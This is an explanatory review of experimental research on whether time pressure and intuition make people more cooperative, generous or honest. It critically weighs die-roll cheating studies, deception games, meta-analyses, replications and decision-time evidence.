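The original experiments show the pattern Rand and colleagues described, but in the later ones it disappears, and women and men respond almost identically. Across all 50 experiments, the difference between the sexes is not significant. Men gave significantly less under intuition (p = 0.002), which fits the self-control account, but the effect is tiny, and Fromell and colleagues warn that their own result and the earlier one may both be false positives. The claim that haste makes women more generous was reasonable in 2016, but later data do not support it.

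### Why analysts still disagree

Capraro's 2024 review relies on these published estimates for both cooperation and giving and does not pool the experiments again. For cooperation, Capraro cites Rand's figures of 3.1 points overall and 1.6 without emotion induction, and adds eleven experimental studies published or circulated since 2020. Five of these found more cooperation under intuition, four found no effect and two found less. In the two studies that found less, people in the slower condition had to give reasons for their choice, which may affect their choices in other ways besides making them think. Capraro concludes that the effect is either zero or positive, "but small and very heterogeneous".

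For giving, Capraro concludes that intuition makes no significant difference overall, citing the average of −0.015 and four newer studies. Two of those studies found no effect, and the other two found effects in opposite directions. Counting studies this way adds little, because it treats large and small studies alike. Calling the cooperation results "heterogeneous" is also questionable, because much of the variation disappeared when six experiments were excluded.

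The analysts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kvarven and colleagues' analysis includes 44 of the 51 pure-cooperation studies in Rand's first analysis. By 2019 Rand was reporting an intent-to-treat result, and the estimate had fallen from 6.1 points to 3.1. They still disagree about which games and instructions count, and about how to interpret a point or so of extra cooperation. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, so Rand takes a small but reliable rise as confirmation. Kvarven and colleagues want an effect that doesn't depend on the rules for including studies, and by that standard there isn't one. Their reading is safer, especially for deadlines, where their estimate is 0.6 points. Publication bias could produce an effect of that size, although Rand found no sign of such bias in statistical tests in 2016.

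For future research, Rand recommends new designs in which participants follow the instructions and understand the game. Kvarven and colleagues reply that unless a better design also makes the effect larger, an experiment would need tens of thousands of participants to detect it.

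## Do people cheat more or less under time pressure?

In two small experiments published in 2012, people in a hurry cheated more on a die roll. Another team repeated one of these experiments with several times as many participants and found no such effect. In some other tasks, hurried people have lied less than people who had to wait, in one of these tasks seemingly because many of the hurried people hadn't noticed they could lie.

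### How an average can reveal cheating

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) ran the experiments in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*. Students rolled a die under a paper cup with a small hole in the top, so that only they could see the result, and then reported the number. The researchers later picked some students at random and paid them 10 shekels (about $2.50) per point.

To detect cheating, the researchers looked at each group's reports as a whole. Rolls of a fair die average 3.5. The average for an honest group of 36 will vary by chance, but it will fall between about 2.9 and 4.1 in 95 experiments out of 100. A higher average is good evidence that some members of the group lied.

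To turn an average into a number of liars, researchers must assume something about how people lie. Suppose a share *s* of the group would report a six whatever they rolled, and the rest tell the truth. The average report is then

6*s* + 3.5(1 − *s*) = 3.5 + 2.5*s*.

An average of 4 would mean that 20 percent of the group would report a six whatever they rolled, assuming that liars always report a six. If liars exaggerate less, for example by reporting a two as a four, it takes more of them to produce the same average.

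### The two original experiments

In Experiment 1, students rolled the die three times but were supposed to report only the first roll. The extra rolls gave them an excuse for cheating. Someone who rolled a two and then a five could report the five and feel less dishonest, because the five did come up. In Experiment 2, students rolled once, so anyone who wanted to report a better number had to invent it.

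About half of the students in each experiment had a deadline, and the others had no time limit. Shalvi and colleagues excluded the six students who missed the deadline, which left 72 in each experiment.

| Experiment | Excuse available | Deadline | Average report, hurried | Average report, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (three rolls) | Yes | 20 seconds | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| 2 (one roll) | No | 8 seconds | 4.38 | 3.42 |

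In Experiment 1 both groups lied, and the hurried group lied more. The unhurried group's average of 3.87 could come from honest reports, but its numbers were too unevenly spread for a fair die. In Experiment 2 only the hurried students lied. If they lied by reporting sixes, their average of 4.38 means that 35 percent of them would have reported a six whatever they rolled. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people automatically lie for gain, and that they hold back only when they have time to think and no excuse. This conclusion adds a role for excuses to the Will hypothesis that honesty takes self-control.

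Hurried students might have misread or forgotten their first roll. To check, the researchers paid 26 other students to remember a roll under the same deadlines, and 25 got it right. Excluding latecomers distorted the results of the cooperation experiments, but it didn't distort these results much because only six of the 150 students were late.

The main weakness was that the experiments were small. The difference of 0.96 points in Experiment 2 has a margin of error of about 0.8, and the difference of 0.69 points in Experiment 1 has a margin of about 0.7. An experiment with 72 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 points. To produce a difference that large, a deadline would have to make 45 of every 100 honest people report a six whatever they roll. An effect that large is hard to believe, so the published differences were probably too high even if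 the effect was real.

### Deciding on a lie before the clock starts

Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013), in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, objected that participants can settle on a lie before they roll the die, since the instructions make it obvious which number pays best. In their experiment, people reported 12 rolls of an eight-sided die, half of them immediately and half after shaking the cup again. In the first six rolls, the 28 people with usable data reported higher numbers after the delay than immediately, but there was no such difference in the last six.

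Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2013) replied in *Honesty requires time* that if their students had chosen their lies in advance, the deadline would have made no difference. They also pointed out that Foerster and colleagues had neither limited nor measured how long people took to report. The second point is fair, and an experiment with 28 people could not have settled much anyway. The first holds only if the original difference was real. If that difference was due to chance, advance planning may be one reason deadlines don't affect cheating on a die roll.

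Hausladen and Nikolaychuk (2024), in *Color me honest! Time pressure and (dis)honest behavior*, tried to keep participants from planning a lie in advance. Some of the 229 participants rolled a die with a different colour on each side, and could see what a colour paid only by moving the cursor over a button on the screen, so they could not know beforehand which colour to report. Participants with an ordinary die reported higher numbers under time pressure than without it (p = 0.062), but time pressure had no detectable effect with the colour die.

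The result for the ordinary die is in the same direction as those of the 2012 experiments, but it is just as fragile because each condition had fewer than 60 people. The colour die also introduced a new temptation. Participants who used it without a deadline reported numbers clearly above the average expected from honest reporting. Many of them looked up the payoffs of several colours, mostly out of curiosity, they said, and some then reported a higher-paying one.

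### The replications

*Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues, 2020) reports two preregistered replications of Experiment 2, the version with one roll and no excuse. In the first, with 428 people, time pressure did not increase cheating. The correlation between the two was 0.05, whereas the original averages imply about 0.27. The two groups' average reported rolls differed by less than 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3. The Bayes factor was 16.06, meaning the results were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one.

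Unlike in the original study, the team tested participants in large groups, which may have affected the result. Shalvi and colleagues had warned in 2012 that people who fear detection may answer honestly when hurried, and a private roll may feel less private in a crowded room. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues therefore ran a second replication with small groups. Among 297 people, time pressure again did not increase cheating (a correlation of 0.03 and a Bayes factor of 9.59).

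These experiments could have missed a small effect, but they make one as large as 0.96 points very unlikely. They undermine the claim that people need time to be honest, but they do not show whether people's first impulse is to be honest. The replicators have suggested that it is. In the University of Amsterdam's *Most people remain decent even when under pressure* (2020), team member Bruno Verschuere says the study fits the view that "most people are decent". But a deadline would also make no difference if a third of people cheated with or without one.

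Verschuere also worked on a newer preregistered experiment, *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In it, 764 people in China rolled three virtual dice on their phones and reported the first roll, as in Experiment 1. The software recorded the true roll, so the researchers could identify each lie. About 27 percent of hurried participants cheated, compared with 25 percent of those without a time limit. That difference of 2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points.

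The deadline in this experiment was mild. It allowed 13 seconds for the whole task and shortened the average time only from 14.1 to 10.4 seconds. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have suspected the software was recording their rolls. Still, the experiment was ten times the size of the original ones, and it found no evidence that people need time to be honest.

### Deception games

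Capraro designed a simple deception game, in which a lie costs another participant money, for *Does the truth come naturally?* (2017). Each participant was assigned to Group 1 or Group 2 and asked to report which. Telling the truth earned the participant and a stranger 10 cents each, while lying earned the participant 20 cents and the stranger 9. Participants read these rules in advance but learned their group number only on the screen where they had to report it. Half were asked to answer within 5 seconds and half to think for at least 30.

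Capraro withheld the group number until the clock started, because people who already know which answer pays best can decide whether to lie before the deadline applies. Foerster and colleagues had criticised the die-roll task for much the same reason. In Capraro's game, hurried participants told the truth more often than those made to wait.

Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2019), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, pointed out two flaws in this design. A lie raised the total payment from 20 cents to 29, so some people with time to think might have lied to increase that total. More seriously, every participant saw their own group number, so someone in a hurry might just type the number on the screen, which would count as honesty even if they had no inclination to be honest.

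The new experiment removed both problems. The liar now earned 15 cents and the stranger 5, so the total stayed at 20 cents. Half the participants saw their own number, as before. The others saw the number of the stranger's group, which was always the opposite of their own, so typing the number on the screen was a lie. The percentages of the 1,389 participants who told the truth were as follows.

| Number on the screen | Told the truth, time pressure | Told the truth, forced delay | Difference |
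|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own group | 65.5% | 56.8% | +8.7 points |
| Stranger's group | 72.5% | 69.7% | +2.8 points |

Hurried people told the truth slightly more often when the screen showed the stranger's number, though chance could explain that difference. If they had just copied what they saw, they would have told the truth less often in that case. Overall, time pressure raised honesty by 5.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 11.

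Copying may still have contributed. Suppose haste adds *h* points of honesty and also makes *k* percent of people switch to copying the number on the screen. Copying raises measured honesty in the first row and lowers it in the second, so *h* + *k* = 8.7 and *h* − *k* = 2.8. Solving these gives *h* ≈ 5.8 and *k* ≈ 3, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. The data favour a real increase in honesty along with some copying, but are too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

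Only 8.4 percent of the hurried participants answered within five seconds. Capraro and colleagues kept the rest in the analysis, which avoids the selection problem that affected the cooperation experiments. Hurried participants still decided much faster than delayed ones, in 10.5 seconds on average compared with 41.4.

Other deception games have given different results. According to Shalvi and colleagues, a 2012 experiment by Gunia and co-authors found less deception among people who had time to think.

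In *Honesty on Trial*, Galarza Arellano, Barandiarán and Mejía (2024) had 420 students at two universities in Lima play six rounds of a deception game. Students with 30 seconds to decide lied about 2 percentage points less than those with 10 seconds, but the direction of the effect differed between the universities. The researchers also enlarged the sample at one university after seeing the results, which makes a small effect hard to trust. Both players earned the most when both lied, so lying was not clearly a way to take advantage of the other player.

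### People who don't notice that they can lie

Some opportunities to lie allow plenty of time for thought, such as filling in a tax return, while others come as a surprise, as when a customs officer stops a traveller at the airport. Konrad, Lohse and Simon (2017) studied the second kind in *Deception under Time Pressure*. (This is Tim Lohse, not the Lohse who worked on the Heidelberg study of cooperation.) They recruited 411 people in Munich, mostly students. Each drew an income from a private computer lottery, with an 80 percent chance of €4 and a 20 percent chance of €10. Participants learned only afterwards that they had to report this income and that the report alone would determine their pay.

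One group had eight seconds to click on either the low or the high amount, while the other had to wait 60 seconds before choosing. Among people who had drawn the low income, 23 percent of the hurried group falsely reported the high one, compared with 35 percent of the group that waited.

Konrad and colleagues excluded the 32 hurried people who missed the deadline. This may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, because liars answered more slowly than honest people (5.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.4), so the latecomers may have included more potential liars. But the exclusions can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 32 had drawn the low income and lied, about 34 percent of the hurried group would have been liars, still just below the other group's 35 percent.

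After the main task, the researchers asked participants whether they had been aware that they could choose whichever answer served them best. Among those with a low income, 65 percent of the people who had to wait 60 seconds said yes, compared with 40 percent of those under time pressure. Among people who had been aware, almost the same share lied in both groups, 47 percent after the wait and 49 percent under time pressure.

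The difference in awareness accounts for nearly all of the difference in lying. After the wait, 65 percent said they had been aware of the opportunity to lie, and 47 percent of those lied, or 31 percent of the whole group. Under time pressure, 40 percent said they had been aware, and 49 percent of those lied, or 20 percent of the whole group. Another 3 or 4 percent of each group lied but said they had not been aware of the opportunity.

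After a 60-second break, Konrad and colleagues unexpectedly let the hurried group revise their reports. Almost all of the liars stuck to their lies, but 36 percent of the people who had been honest now lied. Switching was most common among those who noticed the chance to lie only during the break, 62 percent of whom changed to a lie. The total share of liars rose from 23 to 49 percent, well above the 35 percent in the group that waited before reporting once. People may take an offer to revise a plain fact as a hint that the answer need not be true.

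The measure of awareness is limited because people reported it after they had decided, and someone who told the truth without a struggle may not remember having considered anything else. Konrad and colleagues therefore checked the answers of people who had drawn the high income and so had no lie to explain. The pattern was similar, with 61 percent aware after the wait and 43 percent under time pressure, so time pressure does seem to reduce awareness.

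It is less certain that haste has no effect on whether people lie once they notice that they can. The comparison among aware people covers only 151 participants, and its margin of error is about 16 points. The groups may also differ, because people who spot a chance to lie within eight seconds may be keener on money than those who need a minute. If so, the hurried group should have lied more often than the people who had to wait. They didn't, which could mean that haste made them more honest.

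The finding weakens both main interpretations of the time-pressure experiments. According to the Grace hypothesis, hurried people tell the truth because honesty is their first impulse. But people who haven't noticed an opportunity to lie tell the truth because no other answer has occurred to them, not because they resisted temptation or felt drawn to honesty. According to the Will hypothesis, temptation comes first and reflection restrains it. But in Munich, many people needed time to notice that they could lie before they could be tempted, and the extra time led to more lying. Once people saw the opportunity, there was no sign that thinking longer helped them resist it.

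### Why the tasks give different answers

The experiments differ in who loses from a lie, how much thought lying takes and whether the researcher can detect it.

| Experiment | Who loses | What lying requires | Can researchers identify each lie? | Effect of time pressure on lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalvi and colleagues | Research budget | Reporting a better number | No | More |
| Van der Cruyssen and colleagues | Research budget | Reporting a better number | No | No increase |
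| Cheng and colleagues | Research budget or another participant | Reporting a better number | Yes | None found |
| Capraro and colleagues | Another participant | Working out which number is false | Yes | Less |
| Konrad and colleagues | Research budget | Noticing that a lie is possible | Yes | Less |

The identity of the victim can't explain the whole pattern. The money came from the research budget both in Konrad and colleagues' study, which found less lying under time pressure, and in the die-roll replications, which found no effect.

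Fear of detection is a possible explanation, because time pressure reduced lying only in experiments where the researchers could identify liars. People in a hurry may not have time to judge how likely they are to be caught, and may tell the truth to be safe. But Cheng and colleagues could also identify liars, and they found no effect of time pressure.

The results fit better with the idea that time pressure reduces lying more when the lie takes more thought. In the die-roll task, everyone knows before the clock starts that a higher number pays more, so a deadline interrupts little thinking. In the Munich experiment, people first had to notice the opportunity to lie, and haste prevented many of them from doing so. The deception game falls in between. Capraro and colleagues admitted only people who had correctly answered which choice paid them most, so participants knew that lying was profitable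 but still had to work out which number to type. The effect was also smaller, about 6 points compared with 12 in Munich. This explanation was proposed after the results were known and rests on a handful of experiments. An easy test would be to repeat the Munich experiment and warn half of the participants that they will have to report their income.

The experiments also used different comparison groups. In the die-roll experiments, the comparison group could take as long as it liked, and the larger experiments found no difference in lying. Capraro and colleagues compared hurried people with a group that had to wait at least 30 seconds, and Konrad and colleagues with one that had to wait 60 seconds. Both found less lying in the hurried group, but this could be because the wait increased lying by leaving people with nothing to do except consider the payoffs. Neither experiment had a group without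 a time constraint to check this.

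## Does the effect on honesty depend on the victim or on the liar?

In two meta-analyses covering dozens of experiments, Köbis and colleagues found that people pushed towards intuition lied more on average when the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, but not when the victim was another participant. This fits their social harm account. But Cheng and colleagues did not find this pattern when they varied the victim within one large experiment. Other researchers think the liar matters more than the victim, because honesty comes naturally to some people and cheating to others.

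### What the meta-analyses found

Köbis and colleagues ran two meta-analyses of experiments in which researchers pushed some participants towards intuition and gave everyone a chance to profit by lying. The first compares the share of people who lied, in 73 studies with 12,711 participants. The second compares how much people lied, on a scale from 0 (complete honesty) to 1 (the most profitable lie), in 50 studies with 6,473 participants. The two results can differ because intuition might lead more people to lie or lead the same people to tell bigger lies.

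The victim was abstract in 57 of the 73 studies. In these, promoting intuition raised the odds of lying (the number of liars divided by the number of honest people) by 46 percent. The log odds ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the odds under intuition divided by the odds in the comparison group, was 0.38 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59).

An odds ratio of 1.46 means that the odds of lying are 46 percent higher, not that there are 46 percent more liars. Suppose 30 percent of people lie when nothing pushes them towards intuition. Their odds of lying are 30 ÷ 70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 1.46 gives odds of 0.626, which is a share of 0.626 ÷ 1.626, or 38.5 percent. With intuition, eight or nine more people in every hundred would therefore lie. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to shares of 34 and 44 percent.

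In the 16 studies with a concrete victim, the log odds ratio was −0.04, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.37. Starting again from 30 percent, the share of liars would fall to 29 percent, with an interval from 22 to 38 percent. The effect could therefore be almost as large as the one for abstract victims. The difference between the two kinds of victim just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

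For the size of lies, Köbis and colleagues used Hedges's *g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, like Cohen's *d*, but corrects for small samples. The average *g* was 0.26 in 45 studies with an abstract victim and −0.08 in only five with a concrete one, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.047). However, they classed one 60-person experiment, which found a large increase in lying, as having a concrete victim in the first meta-analysis and an abstract victim in the second. Moving it to the concrete group in the second would make that group's average slightly positive.

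### How far to trust the averages

Results varied widely even among studies with the same kind of victim. Köbis and colleagues estimated that 95 percent of the effects in studies with abstract victims lie between log odds ratios of −0.86 and 1.63. If 30 percent of people normally lie, effects in that range would change the share to between 15 and 69 percent, so the kind of victim leaves most of the variation unexplained.

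The evidence on concrete victims also comes largely from one task. Four experiments by Capraro and co-authors, all using the deception game described in the previous section, include 71 percent of the participants in this group. People lied less under intuition in all four. The other 12 studies are small, and some found more lying under intuition while others found less. When Köbis and colleagues kept only the seven most precise studies, intuition increased lying to abstract victims and reduced lying to concrete ones, as the social harm account predicts. But the only concrete-victim studies among the seven were Capraro's four, so something else about that game, such as the long wait in its comparison group, could explain the result.

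Publication bias is also a concern, more so in the second meta-analysis than in the first. In the first, 41 percent of the studies were unpublished, and significant results were not reliably more common among the published ones. In the second, the odds of publication were 5.3 times higher for a significant result than for a non-significant one.

Köbis and colleagues also recalculated each average as they added studies one at a time, from the most precise to the least. In the 14 most precise studies, which include more than half of the participants, the average effect on the size of lies to abstract victims is 0.00 (interval −0.08 to 0.08). The published average of 0.26 therefore comes from the smaller studies. Publication bias would produce this pattern, though small studies may also have used stronger manipulations. The pattern is weaker for the share of liars, where the log odds ratio is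 0.24 in the 20 most precise studies and 0.38 in all 57.

Köbis and colleagues also checked how the significant p-values were distributed and found more very small ones than chance would produce if none of the effects were real. This is good evidence that some manipulation changed lying in some of the studies, but it doesn't identify which. They estimated from the same distribution that the studies had only about 36 percent power, well below the usual target of 80 percent.

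The manipulations are a weakness. Of the 73 studies, 30 used depletion, 14 time pressure, 11 induction and 7 cognitive load. The remaining 11 compared people working in their native language with people working in a foreign one, and the meta-analysts counted the native language as more intuitive. Cheng and colleagues object that many of the studies used depletion or priming (exposing people to words or ideas meant to influence them unconsciously), two methods with a poor record in replications.

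The averages are also weak evidence about deadlines in particular. The only study the meta-analyses include from the team that repeated the original die-roll experiment is a 17-person pilot. That team's two full replications, with 725 people, appeared later and found no effect of time pressure on cheating.

### Testing the victim directly

Comparing studies with different victims cannot isolate the role of the victim, because those studies also use different tasks. Pitesa, Thau and Pillutla (2013), in *Cognitive control and socially desirable behavior*, varied the victim within the same experiment. They proposed that people's first impulse is to behave well when the effect on someone else is obvious, and to serve themselves when it is not.

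Some participants first did a task that demanded self-control, while others did not. All of them could then cheat for money, which they took from a jar. In the concrete-victim condition, the researchers said that other participants would be paid from the same jar, so taking too much could leave less for them. Participants depleted by the self-control task cheated less when another person would lose money than when nobody would. The victim made no such difference among participants who were not depleted.

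Köbis and colleagues recalculated the effects for two of these experiments. Depletion increased the size of lies by 0.55 and 0.73 standard deviations with an abstract victim, and reduced it by 0.57 and 0.31 with a concrete one. These are big effects, but each comes from a comparison of only about 50 people, and only one of the four is significant on its own. The difference between abstract and concrete victims is more convincing than any single effect, but it still needed a larger test.

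Cheng and colleagues ran that test in their die-roll experiment with 764 people, using time pressure instead of depletion. Participants received 1 to 6 yuan, depending on the number they reported for the first roll. The software never showed a six on that roll, so everyone could gain by lying. In the concrete-victim condition, participants believed they were sharing 7 yuan with another player, who would get less if they claimed more. In the abstract-victim condition, they played alone. The percentages who cheated were as follows.

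| Victim | Time pressure | No time limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 30.9% | 29.3% | +1.6 points |
| Abstract | 23.0% | 20.4% | +2.6 points |

The social harm account predicts that time pressure will increase cheating more in the second row than in the first. The two differences are only 1 point apart, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The Bayes factor of 4.3 modestly favours a model in which neither time pressure nor the victim mattered.

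This result counts strongly against a reversal as large as the one Pitesa and colleagues found, but less strongly against the meta-analysis. If promoting intuition raises the odds of cheating by 46 percent, the cheating rate in the abstract-victim condition should rise from 20.4 percent to about 27 percent. The observed rise of 2.6 points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so an increase of 7 points is still possible.

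The deadline was also weak. It shortened the average time by less than four seconds, and hurried participants rated their time pressure at 2.65 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.39 for the others. Cheng and colleagues excluded 387 of their 1,151 recruits, nearly all because of missing data or an unfinished task. That could bias the comparison if hurried people dropped out for different reasons than the others.

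Contrary to what most people would expect, more participants cheated when another player stood to lose (about 30 percent) than when nobody did (22 percent). The other player was fictitious, and participants may have guessed this. They rated the harm to others at 2.92 out of 5 in the concrete-victim condition and 2.31 in the abstract one, a much smaller difference than Pitesa and colleagues produced with the jar. But disbelief would make the two conditions similar, not increase cheating with a concrete victim. Cheng and colleagues suggest that splitting a fixed sum with a rival felt like a contest, in which trying to win seemed acceptable. If so, a concrete victim does not always make people reluctant to do harm.

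Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) found another result that the social harm account does not predict in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*. Participants reported private die rolls while remembering strings of letters. In two of three experiments, they lied less when the memory task was harder, even though no other participant would lose anything if they lied.

### Honest people and cheaters

Perhaps researchers have been looking for a single intuition when people's intuitions differ. The Grace hypothesis, that honesty comes without effort, may be right about some people, and the Will hypothesis, that honesty takes self-control, may be right about others.

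Early support came from work on moral identity, the importance a person attaches to being moral, but that work has produced two conflicting findings, neither of them firm. According to Cheng and colleagues, a depletion study by Xu and Ma found that people with a strong moral identity tend to be honest by intuition, while people with a weak one tend to be dishonest. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the reverse in an exploratory analysis of their own data. Time pressure roughly tripled the odds of cheating among people with a strong moral identity and had no detectable effect among people with a weak one. This interaction was one of ten they tested and was barely significant (p = 0.046). If the tests were independent and no real interactions existed, there would still be a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result.

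Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, looked for differences between people's brains. They scanned 40 people, mostly students, who looked at pairs of cartoon landscapes and said whether they had found all three differences between them. Half of the 144 pairs had only one or two differences. Participants earned 5 to 40 cents each time they said yes, and they didn't have to point out the differences, so they could cheat by saying yes when they hadn't found three. Someone who never cheated would earn about €7.50, and someone who always did would earn about €35. None of the participants guessed that the study was about honesty.

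On average, participants cheated at 26 percent of their opportunities, but the median was 14 percent because a few people cheated nearly every time. The researchers compared each person's honest and dishonest decisions. More activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps people hold back a response, was associated with a lower chance of cheating among frequent cheaters and a higher chance among people who were usually honest. Speer and colleagues concluded that self-control lets people override their "moral default", whether that default is to cheat or to be honest.

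The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the region because its activity on honest and dishonest decisions differed according to how often people cheated. They then tested for essentially the same relationship in the same 40 people, which tends to exaggerate it. They also did not manipulate self-control. People may hesitate over an unusual choice or notice it more, so the extra activity might accompany any departure from habit without making it possible.

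Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021), in *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending on one's moral default*, addressed the first problem. They recorded electrical brain activity during the Stroop task, a colour-naming test of self-control, and used the pattern to predict honesty in a separate cheating task. The results again fitted the idea of a moral default. This replication is useful because it uses a different method, but it comes from the same team.

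*The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences* (Speer, Martinovici and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with random assignment. The researchers reasoned that stress weakens self-control, so it should exaggerate each person's default. They first measured how often 120 students cheated in the spot-the-difference task. Some students then had to keep a hand in ice-cold water and count backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17, believing that a camera was filming them. The others used lukewarm water and counted to 25. Everyone then repeated the spot-the-difference task.

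Speer and colleagues found that after a procedure meant to cause stress, frequent cheaters cheated more and honest people cheated slightly less. Their main analysis left out the most extreme people, who had little room to change. With everyone included, the effect appeared mainly among the cheaters. They adjusted for how much each person had cheated before but otherwise treated that person's roughly 30 decisions as independent, so their statistics overstate the certainty of the result. They also did not check that the procedure had caused stress.

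In *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked people which side of a square contained more red dots, and sometimes paid more for the wrong answer. They classed people as honest or dishonest by their behaviour when the right answer was clear. When it was ambiguous, the honest people took longer and gave fewer self-interested answers. Li and colleagues infer that honest people needed more self-control in these cases, but people who care about the right answer may just spend longer looking for it.

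### Victim and liar in one experiment

Yin and Zhang (2025), in *Intuition or Deliberation?*, varied the victim and compared honest and dishonest participants in the same experiment. They gave 481 Chinese adolescents a questionnaire on honesty and humility, then gave the top and bottom 15 percent a dice test in which they could cheat. They kept 40 high scorers who had been honest in the test and 40 low scorers who had cheated.

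The students did the spot-the-difference task used by Speer and colleagues and answered twice about each pair of pictures. The first time, they had 1.2 seconds to answer while remembering the positions of five asterisks. They then saw the same pictures and had to think for at least three seconds before answering again. In the condition with a victim, any money they did not claim went to a partner, who was actually the experimenters' assistant. The table shows how often the students falsely claimed to have found three differences.

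| Students | Victim | Fast answer | Slow answer | Fast minus slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | None | 34% | 38% | −4 points |
| Honest | Partner | 21% | 23% | −2 points |
| Dishonest | None | 67% | 56% | +11 points |
| Dishonest | Partner | 49% | 58% | −9 points |

Without a victim, honest students lied less when they answered fast and dishonest students lied more, as the idea of a moral default predicts. With a victim, dishonest students lied less when they answered fast, as the social harm account predicts, while honest students showed no significant difference. Having a victim also reduced cheating in both groups. If these results are right, the effect of answering fast depends on both the victim and the liar.

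But the design makes it hard to know how far the results apply to other people. Yin and Zhang left out the middle 70 percent of students, so the experiment included only those most likely to differ. The fast answer always came first, and students had looked at the pictures for twice as long by the time they gave the second. Some of the false claims must also be mistakes or careless key presses, since even students selected twice for honesty made false claims about a third of the time when there was no victim. Mistakes would be more common in the fast condition.

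Another problem is that the instructions about the partner included the warning "your dishonesty will harm others", which revealed the purpose of a task designed to measure cheating discreetly. Students with little time to think might have responded more to the warning than to the partner's loss.

Yin and Zhang provide some independent support for the moral default, since they worked separately from the team that proposed it and found the predicted pattern in behaviour when there was no victim. They did not test the brain findings. Their results on the victim agree with those of Pitesa and colleagues but not with those of the much larger experiment by Cheng and colleagues. A better test would recruit people without selecting the extremes, measure their usual honesty in advance, and randomly assign both the time limit and whether there is a real victim.

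## Is a fast choice an intuitive choice?

Many researchers have treated speed as a sign of intuition, both when people set their own pace and when an experimenter imposes a deadline. When people set their own pace, a quick choice is usually an easy one, whether it is selfish or generous. A deadline cuts thinking short, but it can also change choices by leaving people less time to look at the payoffs or by causing mistakes.

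### Easy choices are quick

Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) argued in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* that decision times mainly show how torn people are. David Rand and other researchers had found in 2012 that fast deciders gave more, which seemed to show that generosity comes first and calculation later. The 2015 paper helped to overturn that interpretation. In its first three studies, people took longer over intermediate choices than over extremely selfish or extremely cooperative ones. Making participants feel more conflicted slowed their decisions and led to more intermediate choices. In the last two studies, encouraging people to rely on intuition increased cooperation, but it didn't make them feel less torn or make their choices more extreme. Being torn is therefore different from reflecting, and a slow choice may mean only that someone had trouble deciding.

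Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, found the same pattern in one-shot games with 1,454 people. Those who gave everything or nothing decided faster than those who gave an amount in between. Whether fast deciders look generous therefore depends on whether more people give everything or nothing. Suppose people who give everything or nothing take 8 seconds, and people who give half take 14. If 40 percent of a group give everything, 20 percent give nothing and the rest give half, the fast deciders give 67 percent on average and the slow ones 50 percent. If instead 20 percent give everything and 40 percent give nothing, the fast deciders give 33 percent on average.

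An experimenter can also make either kind of choice faster by changing which options are offered. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a study that offers people ales and bourbons. People will choose ale quickly if the ales are mostly better than the bourbons, and bourbon quickly if the bourbons are better, so a fast choice of either drink doesn't show that people prefer it by instinct.

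Krajbich and colleagues then showed the problem in choices about money. In a version of the dictator game, 25 people each made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds on average and generous ones 3.1. Participants chose selfishly 64 percent of the time, because being generous often cost them a lot and helped the other person little. The more often people chose selfishly, the faster their selfish choices were relative to their generous ones (a correlation of 0.6). When the researchers took into account how strongly each person preferred one option to the other, the difference in speed disappeared, so it was not evidence of a selfish instinct.

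Krajbich and colleagues also created a difference by discarding data. In another experiment, 41 people made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later, and took about as long to choose either one. The researchers then kept only the 140 choices in which a typical person would prefer the $25. In this subset, people chose the $25 reliably faster (1.15 seconds) than the larger sum (1.26 seconds), which could be mistaken for evidence that impatience is intuitive.

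In their last experiment, Krajbich and colleagues used the public goods game from the 2012 paper, in which every unit contributed returned 0.5 units to each player. They added versions with returns of 0.3, which made contributing expensive, and 0.9, which made it cheap. The 175 students played all three versions at their own pace. The table shows what percentage of their money they contributed.

| Return to each player | Everyone | Faster half | Slower half | Correlation between time and contribution |
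|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% | +0.34 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% | +0.10 (not significant) |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% | −0.15 |

Fast deciders gave less than slow ones when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. If fast choices reflected a cooperative intuition, fast deciders would have given more in all three versions.

These figures also show that excluding people who miss a deadline can distort a result in either direction. Suppose a deadline had no effect on anyone's contribution, and the slower half of these students missed it. Dropping them only from the hurried group would make contributions appear to rise by 6 points in the version with a return of 0.9 and fall by 12 points in the version with a return of 0.3. In the original experiments, contributing was a popular choice, so the bias favoured the social heuristics hypothesis.

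Measuring conflict directly doesn't reveal the first impulse either. Kieslich and Hilbig (2014), in *Cognitive conflict in social dilemmas*, tracked people's mouse movements as they chose, since the cursor tends to drift towards the other option when someone hesitates. People who defected showed more conflict than people who cooperated, and Kieslich and Hilbig inferred that cooperation is the default. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2015), in *Less cognitive conflict does not imply choice of the default option*, objected that conflict can also come from successfully resisting an impulse. Someone with no selfish impulse and someone who gives in to one at once would both show little conflict.

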